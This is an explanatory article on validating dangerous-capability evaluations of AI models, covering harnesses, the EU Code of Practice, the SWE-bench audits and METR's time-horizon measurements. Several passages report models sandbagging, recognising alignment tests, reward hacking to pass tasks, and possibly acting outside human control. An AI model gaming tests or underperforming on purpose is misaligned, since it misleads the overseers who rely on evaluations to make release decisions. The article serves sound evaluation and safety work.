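# Validating dangerous-capability evaluation pipelines for AI models

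## What it means to validate a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Common subjects are attacking computer networks, making chemical or biological weapons, and acting outside human control. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and compare the number it completes with a threshold the developer chose beforehand.

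Developers use the results of dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with which protections. Governments have begun to act on the results too. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers.

Validating a dangerous-capability evaluation means gathering evidence that its result is reliable enough to support the decision based on it. If the result is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model with too little protection, and if it is too high, the developer may hold back a harmless one. The evidence has to cover the whole evaluation pipeline, from the threat of concern to the reported result, because a mistake at any stage carries through to the result.

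### From a threat to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model would let a small criminal group break into the network of a mid-sized company. Its evaluators write 40 cyber tasks, and the developer announces a threshold of 20 solved tasks. The model solves 12, so the developer reports that it is below the threshold. The process that leads to this report has nine stages.

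The threat model comes first. It specifies who might cause the harm, by what route, and with what resources. It can be quite exact. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the target. That definition concerns attacks on AI developers themselves, but an evaluator needs the same kind of detail. The criminal group in the invented case is weaker, which matters because a model that doesn't help ten professionals might still help two amateurs a lot.

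The evaluators use the threat to define a construct, which is the ability they want to measure. Here it might be "finds and exploits weaknesses in ordinary business software, and moves from one machine to the next, without expert help". They should write this down before they choose any tasks. Otherwise the choice of tasks will define the construct, and the evaluation will measure whatever ability was easiest to build tasks for.

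Each task then needs a starting state, a goal and a way to recognise success. One of the 40 might use a copy of a web server with a known flaw, from which the model has to retrieve a secret string of characters.

A model only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and retries that let it act. Elicitation means getting the best performance the model can give through the harness, a larger budget or further training. These choices can change the score a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant context during a long run. It also cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text)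 improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top of that range, so a score obtained under such conditions is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The right harness depends on the claim. For comparing models, OpenAI recommends a fixed task set, scoring method and budget, with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses. For measuring how much one model can do, it recommends the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use. A threshold decision depends on how much one model can do, so a developer who uses a score from a comparison table to make that decision may understate the danger.

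A model's output varies between attempts, so a score such as "solved 12 of 40" depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow per task and how they count successes. Suppose the model succeeds at a task one time in five. With a single attempt, it has a 20% chance of getting credit. If the evaluators allow five independent attempts and count any success, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Neither rule is wrong in itself, but the five-attempt rule is closer to the situation of an attacker who can retry cheaply and notice when an attempt has worked. For this reason, OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of one success, which in this example is five times the cost of an attempt.

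A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, then decides whether each output counts as a success. There is little room for dispute when a program checks for the secret string, but a lot when an AI model judges whether a written attack plan would have worked.

Aggregation turns 40 outcomes into one number. Evaluators usually weight tasks equally for convenience, so 12 successes on the easiest tasks produce the same score as 12 spread over the whole range of difficulty, although these are different findings. The score also has sampling error. If one treats the 40 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% Wilson interval around 12 successes runs from about 18% to 45%, or roughly 7 to 18 tasks out of 40. That range is below 20 tasks, but it accounts only for sampling error and not for faults in the tasks, the harness or the grading.

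Evaluators need to justify the threshold separately, by explaining why 20 solved tasks, rather than 10 or 30, mark the point where the criminal group gains real help. Part of that justification has to come from outside the evaluation, for instance from how people of known skill perform on the same tasks.

In the last stage, the developer decides how to act on the results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the EU's code commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one they have not yet reached, and to going ahead only when they judge the risk acceptable. They also add safety margins, partly to allow for elicitation that fell short. In the invented case, a margin might mean strengthening safeguards at 15 solved tasks instead of 20.

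### Validity, reliability and error rates

Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct rather than something else. If most of the 40 tasks follow the format of well-known hacking puzzles, a high score may reflect familiarity with such puzzles. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test setting and free of methodological flaws. A task with a missing file weakens it. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Even if the 40 tasks are sound, the result may lack external validity because the test servers, unlike a real company, have no staff who notice intruders.

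*Internal Validity*, Trochim's textbook treatment from social research, applies the term only to claims about cause and effect, such as whether a programme changed pupils' test scores. That narrow sense fits an experiment in which some people work with an AI model and others without, but not a count of solved tasks. People who evaluate AI models generally use the wider sense.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement, by the same or another grader, gives the same result. A trustworthy score requires reliability, but reliability is far from sufficient. If a task is missing a required file, a model will fail it on every run and every grader will agree that it failed, even though the result doesn't show whether the model has the capability being tested.

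Sensitivity and specificity are measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is the probability that the evaluation flags a dangerous capability when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that it raises no flag when the model lacks it. Suppose one could assemble 100 models that really would help the criminal group and 100 that would not. If 80 of the dangerous models solved at least 20 tasks, sensitivity would be 80%. If 90 of the harmless ones solved fewer than 20, specificity would be 90%. Lowering the threshold to 15 would catch more of the dangerous models but also flag more of the harmless ones. Nobody has 200 such models with known abilities, so evaluators have to rely on a few positive controls, which are cases known to have the property in question. How much a below-threshold result should reassure anyone depends on the results on those controls.

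Engineers also distinguish verification from validation in the strict sense. Verification establishes that the pipeline meets its specification, and validation establishes that a pipeline meeting that specification would answer the question asked. In the invented case, verification would include running a reference solution through every task to see that the scorer accepts it, and checking that the model received the specified tools and budget. Validation would include asking security professionals whether a group that could solve half of these tasks could break into a company. Either can fail without the other. A team might run 40 puzzles flawlessly and learn next to nothing about intrusions, or it might design an excellent set of tasks and then run them on a server with a broken network connection. A programmer can repair the connection in an afternoon, but a poor specification requires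 the team to revisit the construct.

### The standard in the EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the nearest thing to an official statement of what a sound evaluation requires. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models and requires every signatory to assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In Appendix 3, signatories promise "high scientific and technical rigour" in their model evaluations, which the glossary divides into three parts.

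| Term | Definition in the glossary | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting, and free of shortcomings of method that could undermine them | Large enough samples; statistical significance and power; disclosure of the environment's settings; control of confounding variables; keeping test data out of training; repeated runs under varied conditions; close inspection of the model's outputs; blinding of human annotators, or figures for their agreement; legible reasoning traces; techniques against evasion of oversight; disclosure of how evaluators create and manage new tests |
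| External validity | Calibration that lets results serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation environment | Documentation of the environment, of the ways it diverges from the real-world context, and of its diversity |
| Reproducibility | Consistent results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions, so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on them | Successful peer review or reproduction by independent third parties; secure release of data, code, methods, environments and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI; use of public interfaces, standards and tools |

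The right-hand column lists examples, and Samwald and colleagues set no minimum number of them. A developer could therefore offer large samples and significance tests, skip inspecting outputs, and still argue that it had shown internal validity. The entry on external validity is even weaker, because all three of its examples are forms of documentation. A signatory that describes how its test servers differ from a company network has produced the suggested evidence, even if scores on those servers predict nothing about company networks.

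The glossary has no entries for construct validity, sensitivity or specificity. Statistical power is close to sensitivity, but it concerns sample size. Appendix 3 also does not require evidence that an evaluation detects a capability known to be present.

The drafters were much firmer on elicitation. Signatories promise to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, to match the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers, and to match the tools and harness that the model will have in use. Their evaluation teams get access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations where appropriate, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the result. They also get enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable in most cases. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is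 similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. These requirements apply to the full assessment before a release, but the lighter, often automated checks that developers run at other points need not meet Appendix 3.

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* dates the Commission's opinion to 1 August 2025. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

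The binding duties are in the AI Act itself. According to the European Commission's FAQ, updated in July 2026, the Code imposes no obligations of its own, and the Commission enforces the Act's obligations with fines from 2 August 2026. These fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan. Signing the Code has a practical advantage because the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way, for example through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. Adherence to the Code is still not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the chapter's opening page.

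Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 and that some of them concerned independent external model evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation. It is also working out how to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an October 2026 event report that presents the AI Office's current views, which may change.

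### How a score of 12 can be wrong

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 lists five hazards that can distort a result: refusals, broken problems, sandbagging, reward hacking and contamination. OpenAI has a stake here, since it is advising people who test its own models and asks them to run at least a baseline through its own coding interface, Codex. But the hazards are not specific to its models, and the list is useful for checking whether the model in the invented evaluation really solved 12 tasks and whether it could have solved more.

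Suppose a reviewer checks whether the score is too low by reading the transcripts, or full records, of the 28 failed runs. In 5 of them, the model refused the task. A refusal reflects the model's safeguards, which an attacker may find a way around, and doesn't measure the underlying ability. The evaluators repeat those 5 tasks on a version of the model without the safeguards, and it solves 3. In 6 other transcripts, the harness discarded the model's earlier findings partway through a long task. With a better harness, the model solves 4 of the 6. (OpenAI discusses weak harnesses at length, but separately from its five hazards.) Another 4 tasks turn out to be unsolvable because a required file is missing.

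The count is now 12 + 3 + 4 = 19 out of 36 solvable tasks. The model has not crossed the threshold if the threshold is 20 tasks, but it has if the threshold is half of the tasks, which is now 18. The developer did not have to specify which it meant while all 40 tasks seemed sound, because half of 40 is 20.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to find because a transcript of a feigned failure can look like a transcript of a real one. In a test that OpenAI describes, the outside evaluator Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment or lead to unlearning, which is further training to remove an ability. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task. Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces and found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples,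 compared with none in the comparison condition. The scores are somewhat reassuring, but they don't settle whether the model would sandbag, because a model that recognises a test for sandbagging has a reason not to sandbag on it.

The score is too high if some of the 12 successes do not demonstrate the capability being tested. Suppose that in 2 of them the model had web access and found a published solution. This is called contamination, a term that also covers answers that appeared in the training data. In 1 other case, the model read the secret string from a file that the task's author had left open by mistake, and never attacked the server. OpenAI classes such shortcuts as reward hacking. In 2 more, an AI grader gave credit for a persuasive description of an attack that the model never carried out.

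That leaves 7 valid successes. The evaluators do not know whether the model could have solved the 2 contaminated tasks without the answer, so they cannot count those tasks as failures and need to replace them with new ones.

METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking.

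Both sets of faults can occur in the same evaluation. Adding the 7 additional successes and removing the 5 doubtful ones would then change the count from 12 to 14, and a reader who saw only the two totals would think the first measurement had been nearly right. A patient reviewer can find most of these errors by reading the transcripts. Unsolvable tasks are an exception, because the model's failed attempts look much like its attempts at a task that is merely too hard for it. To find unsolvable tasks, someone has to examine the task itself and try to solve it.

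## Design review: what the audits of SWE-bench found

A design review is a structured check of an evaluation's purpose, assumptions, tasks and scoring by people who did not build it. It can find faults that are hard to see in transcripts of model runs, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. Since 2024, OpenAI has organised three large reviews of this kind on SWE-bench, a family of coding tests, and each found faults in a large share of the tasks examined.

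Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of a real Python program and a report of a problem in it. The model has to change the code to fix the problem. The tasks come from 12 open-source projects whose programmers had already fixed the problems. Their fix is the reference solution, and the tests they wrote alongside it, which the model doesn't see, grade the model's change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

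According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), SWE-bench was one of several evaluations the company used to track "model autonomy", a risk category in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Fixing bugs is not itself a dangerous capability, but the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of the category's "Medium" level. A test that understated this ability could therefore lead OpenAI to place a model at too low a level. OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench did understate it, because some tasks seemed close to impossible for reasons unrelated to a model's skill.

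### The screening of 2024

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python to examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entrance test for the developers. Three developers then examined each task separately. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated whether the problem report was too vague to be fair and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or more was enough to remove a task. The developers also estimated how long a programmer would need, and they could report other faults in free text, such as tests that were easy to cheat.

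The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. In one task from the scikit-learn project, someone had reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The tests required a warning with one exact wording, which the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model had no access to.

The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. OpenAI released 500 of the roughly 539 that remained as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the long tasks as it could.

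GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise could be due to easier tasks, since fewer of the new ones take more than an hour. But when OpenAI compared scores within each band of difficulty, they rose there too, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which held most of the tasks. This is what one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

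### What stronger models exposed

Eighteen months later, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported.

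At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. In about 49 of the 82, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one task from the pylint project is to change how a diagram tool reads type information, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem with a function of another name fails. In about 26 more, the tests covered work that the report did not describe. One task from the sympy project describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. The remaining 7 had assorted faults.

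Those 82 tasks are 16% of the full set of 500. That is a minimum for the share of faulty tasks, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole set because OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks for being hard to pass, and faulty tests make tasks hard to pass. o3 consistently passed the other 362, so their tests evidently accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones. An audit that starts from failures is good at finding faults that lower the score but poor at finding faults like these, which raise it.

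The developers who reviewed the tests in 2024 knew about this kind of fault, since they caught the scikit-learn test, but they let through the pylint test, which is unfair for the same reason. One likely explanation is that they judged the tests by reading them. A test that imports `get_annotation` looks natural to somebody who has just read a solution containing that function, and the developers were not necessarily experts in the projects. By 2026, OpenAI could also look at many attempted solutions, which showed models fixing the sympy bug correctly and then failing on the two bugs that nobody had mentioned.

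Better models also made the faulty tasks easier to find. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024. Even if it failed all 82 faulty tasks, they made up only a quarter of its failures, so a reviewer who picked a failed task at random would usually have found a sound one. Among the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with, three in five were faulty. As models improve, they solve more of the tasks that are hard but sound, so faulty tasks make up a larger share of the failures. This is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a developer would cite a low score as evidence of safety, but when a model scores low, its failures are least useful for finding faulty tasks.

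The 2024 screening did not address contamination, although OpenAI warned at the time that the tasks had probably appeared in models' training data because they came from public websites. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the Django project, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem report does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the parameter and the approximate version of Django that introduced it.

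OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set. GPT-5 was given the reference solution and up to 15 turns to try different prompts, while a second model judged how much new, task-specific detail the answers contained. For at least some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report. Gemini did so after receiving only a task's identification number.

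Unfair tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test requires a function name that no one could infer, a model that has seen the original fix can pass it, but a model that has not will fail. Higher scores on such tasks therefore reflect exposure to the fix more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro.

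### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate reviews then examined those 286. In the first, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, which put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate of 30% holds only if the filter missed few broken tasks.

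The audit also found the opposite fault: some tests check too little and let incomplete fixes through. The agent review found this problem in 4.1% of the public tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, leaving about 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, as the agent review found, then at least 56 broken tasks counted as solved, or at least 105 on the engineers' count. Lenient tests can explain only about 30 of these passes on the agent review's count and 69 on the engineers'. In the others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement correctly or seen the fix in training. OpenAI had already found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro in February, though much less than in the older set.

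OpenAI traces many of the faults to where the tasks came from. Programmers write issue reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular change, so neither the reports nor the tests are well suited to evaluating models. OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### A procedure for design review

All three checks came after the tests were in use. A review before the first run could ask most of the same questions, and published guidance now covers much of what it would involve. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators on ready-made tests graded by a program or an AI model. Many dangerous-capability evaluations are instead "agentic",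 meaning the model uses tools over many steps. The network thinks much of its advice also applies to these, but for their particular problems it refers readers to other works, including *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu and colleagues. For experiments on whether AI helps people perform a task, it refers them to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*.

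Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is about testing a model's propensity to cause harm rather than its capabilities. Its advice on method is still useful here, because a vague question or a poor grader spoils either kind of test.

The review starts with the claim that the evaluators want the result to support. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. SWE-bench Verified measured whether a change to a Python program passed hidden tests, while OpenAI's framework was concerned with whether a model could act autonomously. Evaluators have to justify inferring one from the other, but according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, developers usually publish results, which often look strong, without explaining why those results indicate safety.

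The reviewers then check the definition of the construct, which the network wants to be precise, to state what it leaves out, and to separate any component skills. In the invented evaluation of 40 cyber tasks, that would mean one score for breaking into a machine and another for moving on to the next one. Otherwise a model that does only the first could get the same total as a model that does only the second. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example of a badly chosen measure from Anthropic's post. A model that refuses every question about suicide does very well on a test that counts refusals, yet gives no help to a person in crisis.

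Next, the evaluators write down the assumptions that must hold for the score to support the claim. One assumption behind SWE-bench was that each problem report contained everything the tests required, and much of the work in all three checks went into testing it.

Domain experts should then solve the tasks, seeing only what the model will see, and submit their answers to the grader. An engineer who fixed the pylint problem under a different function name would have found the fault at once. This step may take less time than critics usually assume. OpenAI estimates that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take under 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour. Engineers who knew the projects might have solved the whole set once in a few hundred hours, whereas the screening involved about 5,100 separate reviews. For longer tasks, a team could have experts solve a sample and read the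 rest. The experts' results also serve as a human baseline, which the network recommends for judging whether a score such as 10% is strong or poor.

A few artificial submissions test the grader cheaply:

| Submission | Correct result | Likely fault if the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all, from a "do-nothing agent" | Fail | The grader gives credit for the starting state |
| The reference solution | Pass | The environment is broken, a file is missing or the grader has a bug |
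| A correct solution by an expert who has not seen the reference | Pass | The tests are too strict, or the instructions leave out a requirement |
| A deliberately incomplete solution | Fail | The tests check too little |

An agent that does nothing can score well when the correct action is to change nothing. Suppose a model must handle a customer who isn't entitled to a refund, and the grader checks only that no money has left the account. An agent that never replies will pass.

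SWE-bench already includes the checks in the first two rows, because some tests must fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. The faulty pylint and sympy tasks meet both conditions. Their tests were written for the reference solution, so they accept it, and only the check in the third row would have exposed them. The reference check still needs repeating whenever the tasks move to new machines. Epoch AI's own runs, described on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, use the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its infrastructure.

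The network says that evaluators who use an AI model as a grader should compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. This comparison is informative only if the human graders largely agree with one another. The network also regards automatic grading as a design decision that needs its own justification, because evaluators are tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily score. According to Business Standard's account of the November post, Anthropic notes that AI graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers and favour models from their own developer. A grader might, for example, rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful content.

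The last step before the full run is to settle the analysis plan. Evaluators decide how many attempts each task gets, what counts as a success, how to combine the results, and what happens to the threshold if some tasks turn out to be broken. They also have to keep the tasks they use to tune prompts and tools separate from the tasks they report. The network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

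That rule works badly for small sets. With 40 tasks, it leaves about 10 for the final score. If the model solves 3 of the 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 60%, which includes a threshold of half the tasks. The network adds that the percentages are rough and that the absolute number of tasks is what usually matters. An evaluator with 40 tasks would probably do better to tune on a separate, similar set and keep all 40 for the final score.

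The network also advises starting with small trial runs to catch bugs before they become expensive. According to Ryan, Anthropic advises developers who can't do everything to at least define the measurement before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report the uncertainty of the result.

A review also depends on who carries it out. Anthropic recommends a mix of measurement specialists, who know how to sample and score, and subject experts, who know which risks are realistic. Reviewers from outside the company also need access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), however, describes the relationship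 between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, since there are no uniform rules and evaluators face possible conflicts of interest.

### Assumptions that evaluators cannot yet justify

Reviewers can test some assumptions by submitting a solution and watching what the grader does, but others are much harder to check. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three assumptions that must hold before a failure to elicit dangerous behaviour from an existing model can count as evidence that it is safe: the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, the test tasks are good stand-ins for the harmful activity, and elicitation has brought out what the model can do.

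The second assumption is that a model that fails the stand-in task is also unable to do the dangerous one. A low score is reassuring only if this is true, and it is false if the model can do the dangerous task another way. In the invented evaluation, a model might fail every task that involves exploiting software and still get into the company by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. Experts can work out what human attackers would try, and evaluators can test a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored version. They are much more doubtful about harm an AI system might cause on its own. Such a system might find routes that no person has thought of, and evaluators would have to draw out nearly everything it can do, even if it underperforms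 on purpose.

Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions. The usual plan is to watch for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when a model shows them. This requires that the precursors do come first, that the tasks measure them, that elicitation brings them out, and that the gap in training compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability is large enough for someone to notice in time. Evaluators must also anticipate new routes to harm, track everything that makes models more capable, and forecast accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify the assumption about the gap at present, because no method exists for predicting its size or even whether there is one. Although SWE-bench Pro has faulty tasks, the rise in its scores from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months suggests how quickly a score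 can pass through the range where a developer might have set a warning level.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regators require developers to publish and justify each of their assumptions, and that independent experts review the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, they think development should stop. An obvious objection is that if nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions, the rule would halt work on high-risk systems whatever the evaluations find. Barnett and Thiergart seem willing to accept that, since they want development of such systems to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability.

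The list of assumptions is useful even to those who reject the halt, because a declared assumption gives readers a specific reason for doubt and reviewers something to test. OpenAI warned in 2024 that contamination of SWE-bench was likely, but SWE-bench Verified remained a standard measure in announcements of new models until OpenAI published its evidence of contamination 18 months later.

Outside reviewers can do more when a developer sets out its whole argument. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traced that argument to its evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

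Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly follows the format that Barnett and Thiergart asked for. Its section on misaligned models presents the argument as numbered claims. One of these, "Threat modeling is sufficient", matches Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption almost word for word. The limitations it lists include that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

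## Reliability: METR's time-horizon measurements

Even with sound tasks, a result can change when someone repeats the runs, or grades or analyses them differently. METR publishes its method, data and corrections, so its time-horizon measurements show how large such changes can be.

METR has used time horizons to judge dangerous capabilities. A time horizon rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This estimate was part of METR's case that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating outside human control.

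### From task results to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who attempt the tasks are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people need 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

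The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. METR estimates h and β separately for each model by choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

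The formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. If p = 0.8, then 1 + (t/h)^β = 1.25, so (t/h)^β = 0.25 and t = h × 0.25^(1/β). A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours would have an 80% horizon of 120 × 0.25 = 30 minutes if its slope were 1, and 120 × 0.25² = 7.5 minutes if its slope were 0.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

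The threat model determines which of the two horizons matters more. The 50% horizon matters more if an attacker can easily retry, but an attacker who would be caught after a single mistake needs a more reliable model.

A horizon of 2 hours refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge of the project, so a new hire or freelancer is a better comparison for the model than an experienced employee.

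### Chance in the runs and in the choice of tasks

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeated attempts average out some of this luck, but less than one might expect. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a model makes six attempts at each of the 31 tasks in the suite that take 8 hours or more, and succeeds on half of the 186 attempts. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, the standard error of the success rate would be about 3.7 percentage points. If the model always solved some of the tasks and never solved the others, repeated attempts at a task would add no information beyond the first, and the standard error would be about 9 points. GPT-5's results lie between these extremes. METR needs more tasks, rather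 than more attempts, to narrow the uncertainty much further.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the evaluation with different data. In each round, a program draws task families at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the curve to the resulting dataset and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

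Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the estimate is. The upper end is high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. METR (2026) called the task suite nearly saturated in its February progress report, and since May its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

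Two models may still differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models attempted the same ones. Comparing results task by task removes a good part of that shared uncertainty, and METR used this method when it changed its software.

### New tasks and new software

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software for running them, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. At the same time, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

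METR also ran some models on the old tasks with the new software, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
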